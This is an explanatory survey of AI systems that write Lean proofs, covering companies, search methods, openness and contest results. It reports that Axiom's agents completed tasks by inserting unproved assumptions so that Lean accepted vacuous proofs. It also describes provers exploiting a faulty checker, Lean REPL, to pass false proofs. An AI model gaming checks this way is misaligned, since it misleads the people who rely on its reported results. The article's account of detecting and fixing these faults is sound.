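# Axiom Math and its rivals in AI for mathematics: Harmonic, AlphaProof, Math Inc and the open Lean provers

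## Lean, the competing groups, and what each sells and releases

Automated theorem proving is the use of computers to find or check mathematical proofs. Such programs date from the 1950s, but in the past few years a handful of companies and laboratories have built new ones around large language models. Most of these systems write proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which proofs are precise enough for a computer to check every step. The best known are AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math; Aristotle, from Harmonic; Gauss, from Math Inc; and AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, whose sister system AlphaGeometry uses its own geometry language. Other provers, such as DeepSeek-Prover, have open weights, which means their makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run the model. General models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini now write Lean too.

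### What a Lean proof guarantees

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm; obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line states the theorem. It takes two natural numbers, m and n, and assumes that m is even (`hm`) and that n is even (`hn`). The conclusion follows the last colon. The other two lines are the proof, and each command in them is a tactic, which carries out one step and leaves zero or more goals still to prove. Mathlib, the community-maintained library of mathematics written in Lean, defines a number as `Even` if it equals a + a for some a. So the two `obtain` commands give numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b. The last line gives a + b as half of m + n, and `omega`, a tactic for routine arithmetic with whole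 numbers, proves the remaining equation.

Tactics can be long, clever and even buggy without doing any harm, because they must produce a fully spelled-out proof. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that proof and accepts or rejects it. The check is the same whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so an AI system can make thousands of bad guesses for every good one, and a referee doesn't need to trust the system.

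Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`. If it replaces the last two lines above, Lean compiles the file with a warning and lets later theorems rely on this one as though somebody had proved it. This is useful for planning a long proof, but a proof that still relies on `sorry` is incomplete. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. The front page of *odd-order*, a public Lean proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem (every finite group of odd order is solvable), shows the output of this command. It lists Lean's three standard axioms and no `sorryAx`, the axiom that appears when a proof relies on `sorry`. The theorem's statement fits on two lines, while Feit and Thompson's 1963 proof filled 255 journal pages.

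A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the 255 pages but still needs to read the two lines, because the kernel cannot check whether a Lean statement says what the mathematician meant. This is the problem of statement fidelity. Suppose somebody adds the assumption `(h : m < m)` to the theorem above. No number is smaller than itself, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so one could "prove" that m + n is even, or odd, or equal to 7. The kernel would accept every proof, but the results would apply to no numbers. Real mistakes are subtler. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 evaluates to 0, and a formula copied straight from a paper can change its meaning.

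Axiom had this problem on a large scale in October 2026, when its agents were translating the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, into Lean. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart), in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), agents in the early part of the project repeatedly finished a task by adding an unproved assumption to the theorem. Lean accepted the results because the proofs were valid under the added assumptions, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on them. People also write wrong statements. Harmonic's method paper, *Aristotle* (2025), reports that four exercises in Terence Tao's Lean-based analysis textbook were false as written and that the prover found a counterexample to each.

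"AI that writes Lean proofs" covers two jobs. One is proving a given statement, where a person supplies the statement in Lean, the system searches for a proof, and Lean's kernel determines whether the proof is valid. The other is autoformalization, where the system starts from ordinary mathematical prose and translates the statement, the proof or both into Lean. A person still has to read the translation to check that it matches the original.

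An appendix by Axiom's Kenny Lau to the 2026 mathematics paper *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* describes a case where AxiomProver wrote both the formal statement of a theorem and its proof. The input was the instruction "Prove Theorem 1.2", a line naming the Lean version, and a draft of the paper that already contained the authors' own proofs. The output was two files, problem.lean, with the statement and all its definitions, and solution.lean, with the proof. A reader can paste both into AXLE, Axiom's free checking service, to confirm that solution.lean proves the statement in problem.lean without changing its definitions. A mathematician still has to compare problem.lean with the paper to judge whether it really expresses Theorem 1.2.

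Translations into Lean are often wrong. In *AIProver*, Ganesh (2026) tested dozens of systems on research-level material and checked whether their Lean translations both compiled and preserved the original meaning. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 41.9% on its own and 79.8% with access to Ganesh's system.

### The groups and their products

Carina Hong founded Axiom in 2025. B Capital led a $64 million seed round that October, according to Sacra's investor-research profile *Axiom Math*. Menlo Ventures led a $200 million Series A in March 2026 at a $1.6 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). Axiom's stated aim widened between the two rounds. In TWIML AI's podcast interview *Building an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong* (2025), Hong talked about a self-improving AI mathematician. By the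 Series A, the company's slogan was "verified AI", and its target was the large volume of AI-written software that nobody has time to check.

Menlo Ventures, an Axiom investor, overstates what Lean can do when it argues that language models will always hallucinate and that "Axiom is the company that solves this." A formal proof can guarantee that a program meets its specification, but somebody has to write the specification, and a wrong one is as worthless as a wrong theorem. Customers will face the same fidelity problem in their own code. Sacra found no revenue at Axiom and expected the first customers to come from quantitative finance. The public can use AXLE today, but in July 2026 the appendix to *Formalized q-series* (2026), a Lean library of classical identities that AxiomProver helped to build, still described the prover as "currently under development".

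Harmonic is further along as a product company. Vlad Tenev, who also runs the brokerage Robinhood, and Tudor Achim founded it in 2023 to build "mathematical superintelligence". Ribbit Capital led a $120 million Series C in November 2025 that valued Harmonic at $1.45 billion. That is close to Axiom's valuation, but anyone can try Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, through a website, an API or a Python library. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) is a case study on the "grasshopper" problem from the 2009 International Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2026 Harmonic extended Aristotle to software in C and to hardware designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Harmonic and Axiom both started with pure mathematics and now want to sell verification to engineers, presumably because engineers have larger budgets.

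Math Inc focuses more narrowly on autoformalization. Its agent, Gauss, announced in 2025, takes mathematics that people have already proved and translates it into Lean. The product's value depends mostly on whether the Lean statements mean the same thing as the originals. Jesse Han, the company's chief executive, co-wrote a well-known Lean proof that the continuum hypothesis is independent of the usual axioms of set theory, years before language models could do such work.

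Google DeepMind's parent company does not need a prover to make money. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry solves olympiad geometry problems. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the score of 28 out of 42 on the 2024 Olympiad problems belongs to both systems together, though popular accounts tend to conflate them. Neither started out as a product, and their main output so far has been papers and demonstrations.

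Open provers come from companies, universities and non-profits. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory better known for its general models, released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025. A team centred on Princeton makes Goedel-Prover. Kimina-Prover comes from Project Numina, a non-profit for open mathematical AI, and the team behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models. All three are now old by the field's standards. The most useful newcomer of 2026 seems to be Leanstral 1.5, from the French company Mistral. Ganesh retrained this 119-billion-parameter model together with the software around it, raising its semantic correctness from 15.7% to 36.7% with four attempts per problem. The retrained system beat Aristotle and every other open-weight system in the comparison.

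University groups keep releasing smaller provers, such as *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) and *NanoProof* (2026). NanoProof has Czech funding and computing time on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes an open agent system. Open groups have also moved into code verification, a market that Axiom and Harmonic are pursuing. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) lists Goedel-Code-Prover, which applies the same approach to programs, as related work.

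### What each group makes public

"Open" can mean several things here, and a group can be open in one sense but not in another. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| System | Proofs | Method paper | Code | Weights | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver (Axiom) | Yes | None found; a paper covers AXLE | Not released | Not released | AXLE only |
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | Yes | Yes | Client library only | Not released | Website and API |
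| Gauss (Math Inc) | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| AlphaProof (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | Not released | Not released | Unconfirmed |
| AlphaGeometry, first version (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Download |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | For benchmarks | Yes | No training code | Yes | Download |
| Goedel-Prover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Download |
| Kimina-Prover | Unconfirmed | Yes | Checking server | Yes | Download |
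| Leanstral 1.5 (Mistral) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes | Download |

No company has published more Lean than Axiom, but it has published very little about its prover. The project site by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, links to 43.1 million lines on GitHub. In November the company added *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, about 16 million lines of algebraic geometry meant for reuse. Axiom's checking tools are free, and *AXLE* (2026) documents them in detail.

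In *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the January post that released AxiomProver's answers to the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, Axiom said a technical report on the system would follow. Eleven months later there is no sign of one. Researchers seem to cite other sources instead. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), from October, lists Axiom's pages on the Putnam and the 2026 Olympiad, as well as the AXLE documentation, among its references.

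A few published details show outsiders what goes into AxiomProver and what comes out. The notes that Axiom published with the Putnam proofs give the running time and the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) for each problem. The first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens, for a proof of 652 lines. The appendix to *Formalized q-series* lists what the team gave AxiomProver for each task, including, for one identity, fragments of the team's own draft library.

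It is less clear what runs in between, including whose models Axiom uses. Machine Heart reported that the classification project used a changing mix of several models and that Axiom had not published the list. Axiom's own descriptions are consistent with that report but don't confirm it. Its Putnam notes call AxiomProver an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover". In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the announcement of the classification, the company credits "swarms of dozens of AI agents" directed by its staff. In *Releasing AXLE*, Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) mention training "our in-house AI models", so Axiom has some of its own. To judge what a specialised prover adds, it would help a good deal to know whether those models or a general model from one of the large laboratories wrote most of the 43 million lines.

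### The argument over secrecy

Axiom has a clear commercial reason to disclose little. Investors have put $264 million into the company over two rounds, and much of what it builds on is free. Sacra's *Axiom at Risk of Commoditization* warns that the company may end up selling a workflow that customers can get free or nearly free from open tools or from general models they already pay for.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an elaborate agent settled 9 of 353 open problems from the list of the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent, which alternates between generating proof attempts with a language model and checking them in Lean, then solved the same problems but cost more on the hardest ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a specialist's advantage is largely knowing how to get hard proofs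 cheaply, and every competitor could learn that from a good methods paper.

Axiom has given away tens of millions of lines of formal mathematics, which suggests that it sees its advantage in its systems rather than its data. Keeping the data private might have helped it, because a company that can produce formal mathematics in bulk has something its rivals lack. Hong told TWIML AI that such data is desperately scarce compared with ordinary code.

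Secrecy also does less damage here than in most sciences. Nobody can be sure of a drug if the laboratory hides how it was made, but anyone with enough computing power can download an Axiom proof and run the kernel on it, even if Axiom hides how it found the proof. A proof that passes establishes the theorem, provided the statement is right. Readers can check the statement using the Lean files, without the prover, but this takes patience, which may be scarce. Putting the code online makes expert review possible, but somebody still has to do it. Machine Heart noted that Axiom's repository for the classification lists its review status as self-assessed. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October 2026 meeting of thirty-two mathematicians at Harvard, recommends that subject experts guide the building and upkeep of formal libraries.

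The kernel cannot verify claims about the prover, such as Axiom's claim that AxiomProver is autonomous. It also doesn't show how many problems the system failed on, how much the successes cost, or how much a mathematician's hint helped. Anyone can rerun the test on an open-weight model, and Ganesh could go further and rebuild the model. Outsiders can at least submit their own problems to Aristotle and count the failures. For AxiomProver, they have to rely on Axiom's statements and a few appendices.

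This is a problem for honest users too. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that journals should require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. He opens with an example, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and listing each thing it did for the essay. A mathematician who relied on AxiomProver could name the product and the task, but not the models it used.

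The most prominent objection comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group asks the frontier laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. It is concerned more with understanding than with correctness. By custom, mathematicians understand the arguments they publish, answer for them, and travel to explain them to colleagues. A proof from a private model can pass every check without anyone being able to do this. More than 600 mathematicians answered the group's survey, although its questions were about one episode, in which OpenAI announced a large batch of results without the details.

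OpenAI did part of what the group asked. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated October 6, it released the results on GitHub with Lean proofs and research details, and said it had drawn on the group's recommendations. But it had still used an internal model to get the results, which the group had asked it to stop doing. Axiom is much smaller than the companies the group had in mind, but AxiomProver is just as inaccessible to outside mathematicians.

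*Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (2026), a paper on additive number theory, shows one way mathematicians can use access to Aristotle. Two contributors, one with a Harmonic address, used it to find and check the first proofs of several results. A third, M. B. Nathanson, studied those proofs and questioned Aristotle through its chat interface wherever the reasoning was unclear. He then wrote the proofs that appear in the paper, borrowing some of Aristotle's methods.

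## How each system finds a proof

All of these systems generate pieces of a proof and use Lean to reject the bad ones. They differ mainly in how much they generate at a time. AlphaProof generates one tactic at a time, Aristotle also generates lemmas, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes whole proofs. The newest agents edit a Lean file for hours, much as a programmer would.

### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry

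AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025, treats proving as a one-player game. The position is the list of goals still to prove, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. A neural network proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search chooses which proposals to follow.

Two open provers, *NanoProof* and Reap, copy this search closely. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, give the selection rule. In slightly simplified notation, the score of a tactic a is:

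score(a) = γᵏ + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

- k is the number of further steps the network expects to need after a.
- γ is a constant below 1, so a shorter expected proof gives a higher score.
- P(a) is the probability the network assigns to a, compared with the other tactics it has proposed for the same goal.
- N is the number of times the search has visited this goal, and n(a) is the number of times it has gone on to try a.
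- c is a weight that grows slowly with N.

The search follows the tactic with the highest score. If it has never tried a tactic, it sets the first term to zero. Suppose the search has visited a goal 16 times, with γ = 0.9 and c = 1:

| Tactic | P(a) | n(a) | k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | 6 | 0.53 + 0.20 = 0.73 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | unknown | 0 + 1.20 = 1.20 |

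The search tries C because it has no information about C yet. If the network then predicts 30 more steps after C, C's score drops to 0.66 and the search goes back to B.

The number of possible tactics is unlimited, so the search can't list them all, as a chess program can with legal moves. Instead, the network samples a few (six at a time in *NanoProof*), then samples more at goals the search revisits often.

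Some tactics split a goal in two. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and an inductive step, and the proof needs both. If the network predicts 2 steps for the base case and 8 for the inductive step, Reap scores the pair as 8, not 10. It also works on the harder part first, which makes sense because proving the easier part is no use if the harder part turns out to be impossible. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the same rule in AlphaProof.

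The search can't always treat the parts separately. One way to prove 2 ≤ 5 is to find a number m with 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. Until the search picks m, the two goals depend on each other, so it has to treat them together.

Training uses the same search. The system attempts a large collection of theorems, keeps the proofs that Lean accepts, and trains the network to propose the tactics in them and to predict how many steps remain. *NanoProof* gives shallower proofs a higher reward, measuring depth as the number of steps along the longest branch. It also picks theorems that the prover sometimes but not always proves, because the network learns little from the others.

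When a problem is still too hard, AlphaProof keeps training at test time. It generates variants of the problem, attempts them with the same search, and learns from the ones it proves. A variant might be a special case, or the same claim with an extra assumption. Even if every attempt at the original problem fails, the network can learn from proving an easier variant that uses the same idea. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that an extension of Kimina-Prover also trains at test time.

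All this takes a lot of computation. *NanoProof* lists AlphaProof's reported usage in TPU-days (one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day). Translating the training problems into Lean took 100,000 TPU-days, the main training took 80,000, and test-time training took 500 for each problem. Wang and colleagues trained Reap's small model, which is much weaker than AlphaProof, by reinforcement learning in 60 GPU-days.

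AlphaGeometry instead combines a deduction engine with a language model. The engine starts with the facts in the problem and applies geometric rules until it finds nothing new. It also solves equations between angles and lengths. If it gets stuck, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine starts again. For example, to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, one can add the midpoint M of BC. The triangles ABM and ACM then have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. The language model has to suggest M because the engine can't introduce it. The deductions are left to the engine, which is reliable, because the language model might make mistakes in them.

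### Aristotle: search plus lemmas

Harmonic's system also searches for proofs step by step, with a model of more than 200 billion parameters. According to *Aristotle*, a single move can contain several tactics and comments in English, and the model can reason at length before choosing it. The search merges positions that differ only superficially, so it doesn't have to prove the same goal twice. It can also try to prove the negation of a goal. Language models often propose false lemmas, and without this option the search would waste computation trying to prove them.

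The lemmas come from a second part of the system, which works in a loop:

1. A language model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
2. It reorganises the proof as a series of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean checks the translations, and the model corrects any that produce errors.
5. The search tries to prove the lemmas, then the theorem.

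If the theorem remains unproved, the model gets back its list of lemmas, each marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved lemmas and writes new ones. It has to account for two possibilities: the earlier plan was wrong, or it was right but its steps were too large for the search.

The informal proof can contain mistakes and still be useful. On a problem about sequences from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Aristotle's informal proof confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. Its formal proof kept the main idea and fixed the error.

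Like AlphaProof, Aristotle trains at test time, but it trains on records of its own attempts at the problem and its lemmas, so a trick that works for one lemma can help with the next. Before the Olympiad, Harmonic found that the retrained model solved hard problems that the original model could not solve with the same amount of search.

For geometry, Aristotle uses a separate solver modelled on AlphaGeometry. Harmonic's deduction engine, Yuclid, is up to 500 times faster than the one in the first AlphaGeometry. It solves 17 of a standard set of 30 olympiad problems in under a second. On the other 13, it runs out of deductions, and most of those problems probably need an extra point or line in the diagram.

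### DeepSeek-Prover-V2: a skeleton with gaps

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses a large model to plan a proof and a small one to fill in the details. DeepSeek-V3, a general model, first reasons about the theorem in ordinary language. It then writes a Lean skeleton, a proof broken into intermediate claims, each with `sorry` in place of its proof. A prover with 7 billion parameters tries to prove each claim and can use the earlier claims as assumptions.

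Here is how this might go for a small theorem, that n is less than 2ⁿ for every natural number n. The planner notices that n ≤ n² and suggests going through n²:

```lean
theorem below_power (n : ℕ) : n < 2 ^ n := by
  have h1 : n ≤ n ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h2 : n ^ 2 < 2 ^ n := by sorry
  exact lt_of_le_of_lt h1 h2
```

Lean accepts this skeleton because the theorem does follow from the two claims. The small prover easily fills the first gap, using the fact that n ≤ n · n. It can never fill the second, because that claim is false when n = 2, where both sides equal 4. A system that also tries to disprove its goals, as Aristotle does, could find this counterexample quickly, while one that doesn't would only produce more failed attempts.

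No amount of work on the second gap will help, so the planner needs a new plan. It switches to induction, which again splits the goal in two:

```lean
theorem below_power (n : ℕ) : n < 2 ^ n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => norm_num
  | succ k ih =>
    have h3 : 2 ^ (k + 1) = 2 ^ k + 2 ^ k := by ring
    omega
```

The base case, 0 < 2⁰, is simple arithmetic. In the inductive step, `ih` is the assumption that k < 2ᵏ. Doubling 2ᵏ adds at least 1, so k + 1 < 2ᵏ⁺¹. Both parts now have proofs without `sorry`, and the kernel accepts the theorem. The claim that n ≤ n² was true, but the final proof doesn't need it.

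DeepSeek used this method mainly to make training data. The team looked for problems that the small prover couldn't solve whole but where it could fill every gap. For each one, they joined the pieces into a complete proof and attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. This produced only a few hundred examples, but training on them taught a 671-billion-parameter model to plan a proof and write it out in full.

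The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning. In each round the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems and received a reward of 1 for every proof Lean accepted and 0 for the rest. Its proofs often departed from its own plan, so early in training the team also rewarded it for including every planned lemma.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 no longer leads the open models built for Lean. The strongest is now probably Mistral's Leanstral 1.5, with a published score of 34 on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) did better with an open general model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which they connected to Lean. It solved 43 of the 100 problems at a cost of at most $14.35 each.

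### What is known about AxiomProver and Gauss

Axiom hasn't published how AxiomProver's agents divide the work, how they choose between competing plans, or whether any agent searches tactic by tactic as AlphaProof does. It also hasn't described how it trained its own models.

The best clues to how AxiomProver works are the times and token counts in Axiom's notes on the 2025 Putnam. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of 2,682 minutes and about 105 million tokens for the twelve problems. Problem B4 took about as long as A1 but used only 249,000 tokens, compared with 7 million for A1. Either the count for B4 is incomplete, or AxiomProver spent most of that time on work other than generating text, such as running Lean.

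Gauss translates existing proofs, so it has less to discover, but how much help it gets can vary within one project. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that, in its work on sphere packing, Gauss built on a human-prepared blueprint for dimension 8 but worked from the original paper for dimension 24. A blueprint is a plan of the whole proof that lists each lemma and what it depends on, so a good one means much of the planning is already done.

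Math Inc also has a system called OpenGauss, which Moalla and colleagues describe as a general coding agent with written instructions to plan and review its work. It is unclear how closely OpenGauss resembles Gauss, or which models Gauss runs on.

### General models with access to Lean

The remaining designs train no prover. LEAP, from a team at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, uses only Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model. For each goal, Gemini writes an informal argument, translates it into Lean and corrects it using Lean's error messages. If this fails, Gemini writes a proof skeleton that introduces new lemmas and has `sorry` only in those lemmas. Lean checks that the goal follows from the lemmas, and Gemini judges in a separate call whether they are easier than the goal.

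LEAP stores all this in a graph. A goal can have several alternative plans, and LEAP can reuse a lemma from one plan in another, so if one plan fails, it can try a new one without losing what it has already proved.

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on Lean-IMO-Bench, 60 olympiad-style problems that experts translated into Lean by hand. They compared it with Aristotle, the open prover Goedel-Prover-V2, and Hilbert, which combines Goedel-Prover-V2 with Gemini. They also ran Numina-Lean-Agent, which gives the coding agent Claude Code tools for searching Lean's libraries and lets it query other models when it is stuck.

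| System | Models | Attempts per problem | Basic (of 30) | Advanced (of 30) | Total (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 3 | 0 | 3 (5%) |
| Gemini alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 128 | 6 | 1 | 7 (12%) |
| Hilbert | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 11 | 2 | 13 (22%) |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 13 | 7 | 20 (33%) |
| Aristotle | Harmonic's own | 2 | 23 | 6 | 29 (48%) |
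| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 23 | 13 | 36 (60%) |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 25 | 17 | 42 (70%) |

The paper's summary gives Gemini's score without LEAP as "under 10%", but its results show 12% with 128 attempts. A single attempt succeeds about 2% of the time. Either way, the improvement is large, and it comes entirely from the system around the model because the model is the same.

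The comparison with Aristotle is harder to interpret because, although each system had two attempts, one attempt can involve far more computation than another. LEAP's attempts are long, taking 822 minutes and about 28 million tokens for the twelve Putnam problems. Still, Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude also beat Aristotle, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually good design.

Kung and colleagues tested how much LEAP depends on its structure by removing parts of it. When they stopped it from sharing lemmas between plans, its score fell from 42 to 34. When they also removed the planning and just let Gemini revise a proof up to 20 times, it solved 11 of the 30 basic problems, compared with 25 for the full system.

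Moalla and colleagues built a system, h1, that can make far more than 20 revisions and imposes no plan on the model. The model edits a Lean file, gets the errors back after every edit, and chooses when to submit the file as a finished proof. If the submission fails, the model summarises its findings and continues. Some successful attempts went through more than 1,000 of these summaries or ran for 95 hours.

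With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 of 672 Putnam problems at an estimated $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect, which divides a proof into lemmas and gives them to separate agents, solved 597 with the same model at $1.47 each. The difference was larger on the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam. Numina-Lean-Agent used a workflow designed for that problem, with a budget of $1,000, while h1 solved it with GPT-5.2 for $81.52. Elaborate planning probably helps most when a model has little time, and some of LEAP's advantage might disappear in a longer run.

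### Where the designs break

All these systems rely on Lean to check their proofs, and a prover trained against a faulty checker can learn to exploit the fault. *NanoProof* found 12 false proofs that were accepted by an older version of Lean REPL, a tool for running Lean one step at a time. The tool accepted them because it didn't send each step to Lean's kernel. Lean itself rejects the one printed in the paper. *NanoProof* and Reap now recheck every finished proof from the beginning.

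Searching one tactic at a time also wastes effort on steps that change a goal without making it easier. In one run, *NanoProof* discarded 18% of otherwise valid tactics because they led back to an earlier goal. It used 30 tactics to prove one identity that a school student could check by multiplying out brackets, when 3 would have been enough.

Systems that plan can go in circles too, and Lean's checks don't prevent this. Without the model call that judges new lemmas, LEAP failed all eight attempts at the hardest 2025 Putnam problem, which the full system had solved in two. In one failed attempt, it proposed a lemma identical to the theorem two levels up. The proof skeleton was valid because a statement follows from itself, but LEAP had made no progress and repeated the same step until its budget ran out.

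Models trained to write whole proofs have trouble correcting them. When Kung and colleagues replaced 128 separate attempts with one attempt and up to 20 corrections, Gemini's score on the basic problems rose from 6 to 11, while Goedel-Prover-V2's fell from 3 to 2. General models seem better at using error messages, which may be why they have gained so much from repeated correction.

The models also depend heavily on the tools around them. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 Putnam problems in an earlier, simple loop, but did better in h1 with the same budget.

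Geometry remains difficult for all of them. LEAP solved only 2 of the 14 geometry problems in Lean-IMO-Bench, though it solved every problem in algebra and number theory. Aristotle solved only 1, presumably because its geometry solver works outside Lean and couldn't help with problems stated in Lean.

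## Results in contests and on benchmarks

Contests are good tests of AI provers because human scores are available for comparison and the problems are new each year, so a system that attempts them promptly can't have seen the solutions in training. The International Mathematical Olympiad, for school students, has six problems worth 7 points each, for a total of 42, given in two sessions of four and a half hours. The Putnam, for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, has twelve problems worth 10 points each, for a total of 120, given in two sessions of three hours. More than half of its roughly 4,000 entrants score zero, as Hong says in Madrona's *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, an interview by a venture firm that has invested in Axiom.

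### The Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

The conditions behind these scores vary a lot:

| System | Year | Result | Time | Form of proof | Who wrote the formal statements | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | 28 points | Minutes to three days per problem | Lean; geometry language for one problem | Human experts | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | 35 points | Within the contest limit | Prose | None needed | Olympiad coordinators |
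| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | 35 points | Within the contest limit | Prose | None needed | Three former medallists |
| Aristotle | 2025 | 5 of 6 problems | Not announced | Lean | Harmonic | Lean |
| AxiomProver | 2026 | 6 of 6 problems | Unconfirmed | Lean | Unconfirmed | Lean |
| RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 2026 | 42 points | Within a limit set for AI entries | Prose | None needed | Olympiad organisers |
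| Huawei's Celia | 2026 | 42 points | Within a limit set for AI entries | Prose | None needed | Olympiad organisers |

Google DeepMind scored 28 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. In the forum thread *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours* (Zheng, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard counts only three of the four solutions as Lean solutions, because AlphaGeometry relies on a computed diagram for facts such as which side of a line a point lies on, whereas a Lean proof has to establish them.

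A year later, two general models did better without Lean. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a version of Gemini that read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the time students get. Google had given it a collection of good solutions and general hints on Olympiad problems. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model got the same score with no internet access or other tools. Neither model solved the sixth problem.

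Prose proofs need graders, and the grading caused an argument. The coordinators who mark the students' work also marked Google's. OpenAI used three former medallists, as Junyan Xu noted in Jiang's forum thread *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025). In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of the 2025 coordinators complains that company representatives carried laptops around the closing party and asked for marks on the spot. Students' marks come from a slower process, with confidential marking schemes and discussion among coordinators and team leaders. Nobody had agreed rules for AI entries. The Olympiad confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and correct, but it didn't examine the model or how Google had run it. Both companies published their proofs, so outsiders can check the mathematics, but they have to take the companies' word that the models kept to the time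 limit and had no human help.

### Harmonic's Lean proofs under inspection

Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* presented Lean as the solution to these problems. The company published formal proofs of five problems and said that they "critically did not require human checking". Lean users still checked the proofs in Meiburg's forum thread *Harmonic* (2025) and questioned some of what they found.

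Joseph Myers, who writes Lean versions of Olympiad problems, noticed that Harmonic's Lean statements already contained the answers. Many Olympiad problems ask for a number or a formula, so a contestant has to find the answer and then prove it. All five of the 2025 problems outside geometry were of this kind. Tudor Achim replied that a separate system had proposed the answers and passed nothing else to the prover, but he wouldn't say how that system worked. AlphaProof also worked with suggested answers in 2024. The researcher Jason Rute recalls that Gemini supplied them and that AlphaProof tried to prove and disprove each one, which quickly eliminated the wrong ones. Harmonic can fairly claim that its software found the answers, but its Lean prover only had to prove them.

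Harmonic also wrote its own Lean statements, which makes its result harder to compare with anyone else's. For example, the first problem that year was about lines in the plane, and a Lean statement of it can use real coordinates or reduce the problem to whole numbers. The whole-number version may be easier to prove. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, had published neutral versions and warned that groups using different ones would have "earned criticism for evading comparability". Achim answered that without an official AI contest there were no official statements to use. According to Myers, the organisers had been ready to supply Lean versions, but the AI groups wanted only the English.

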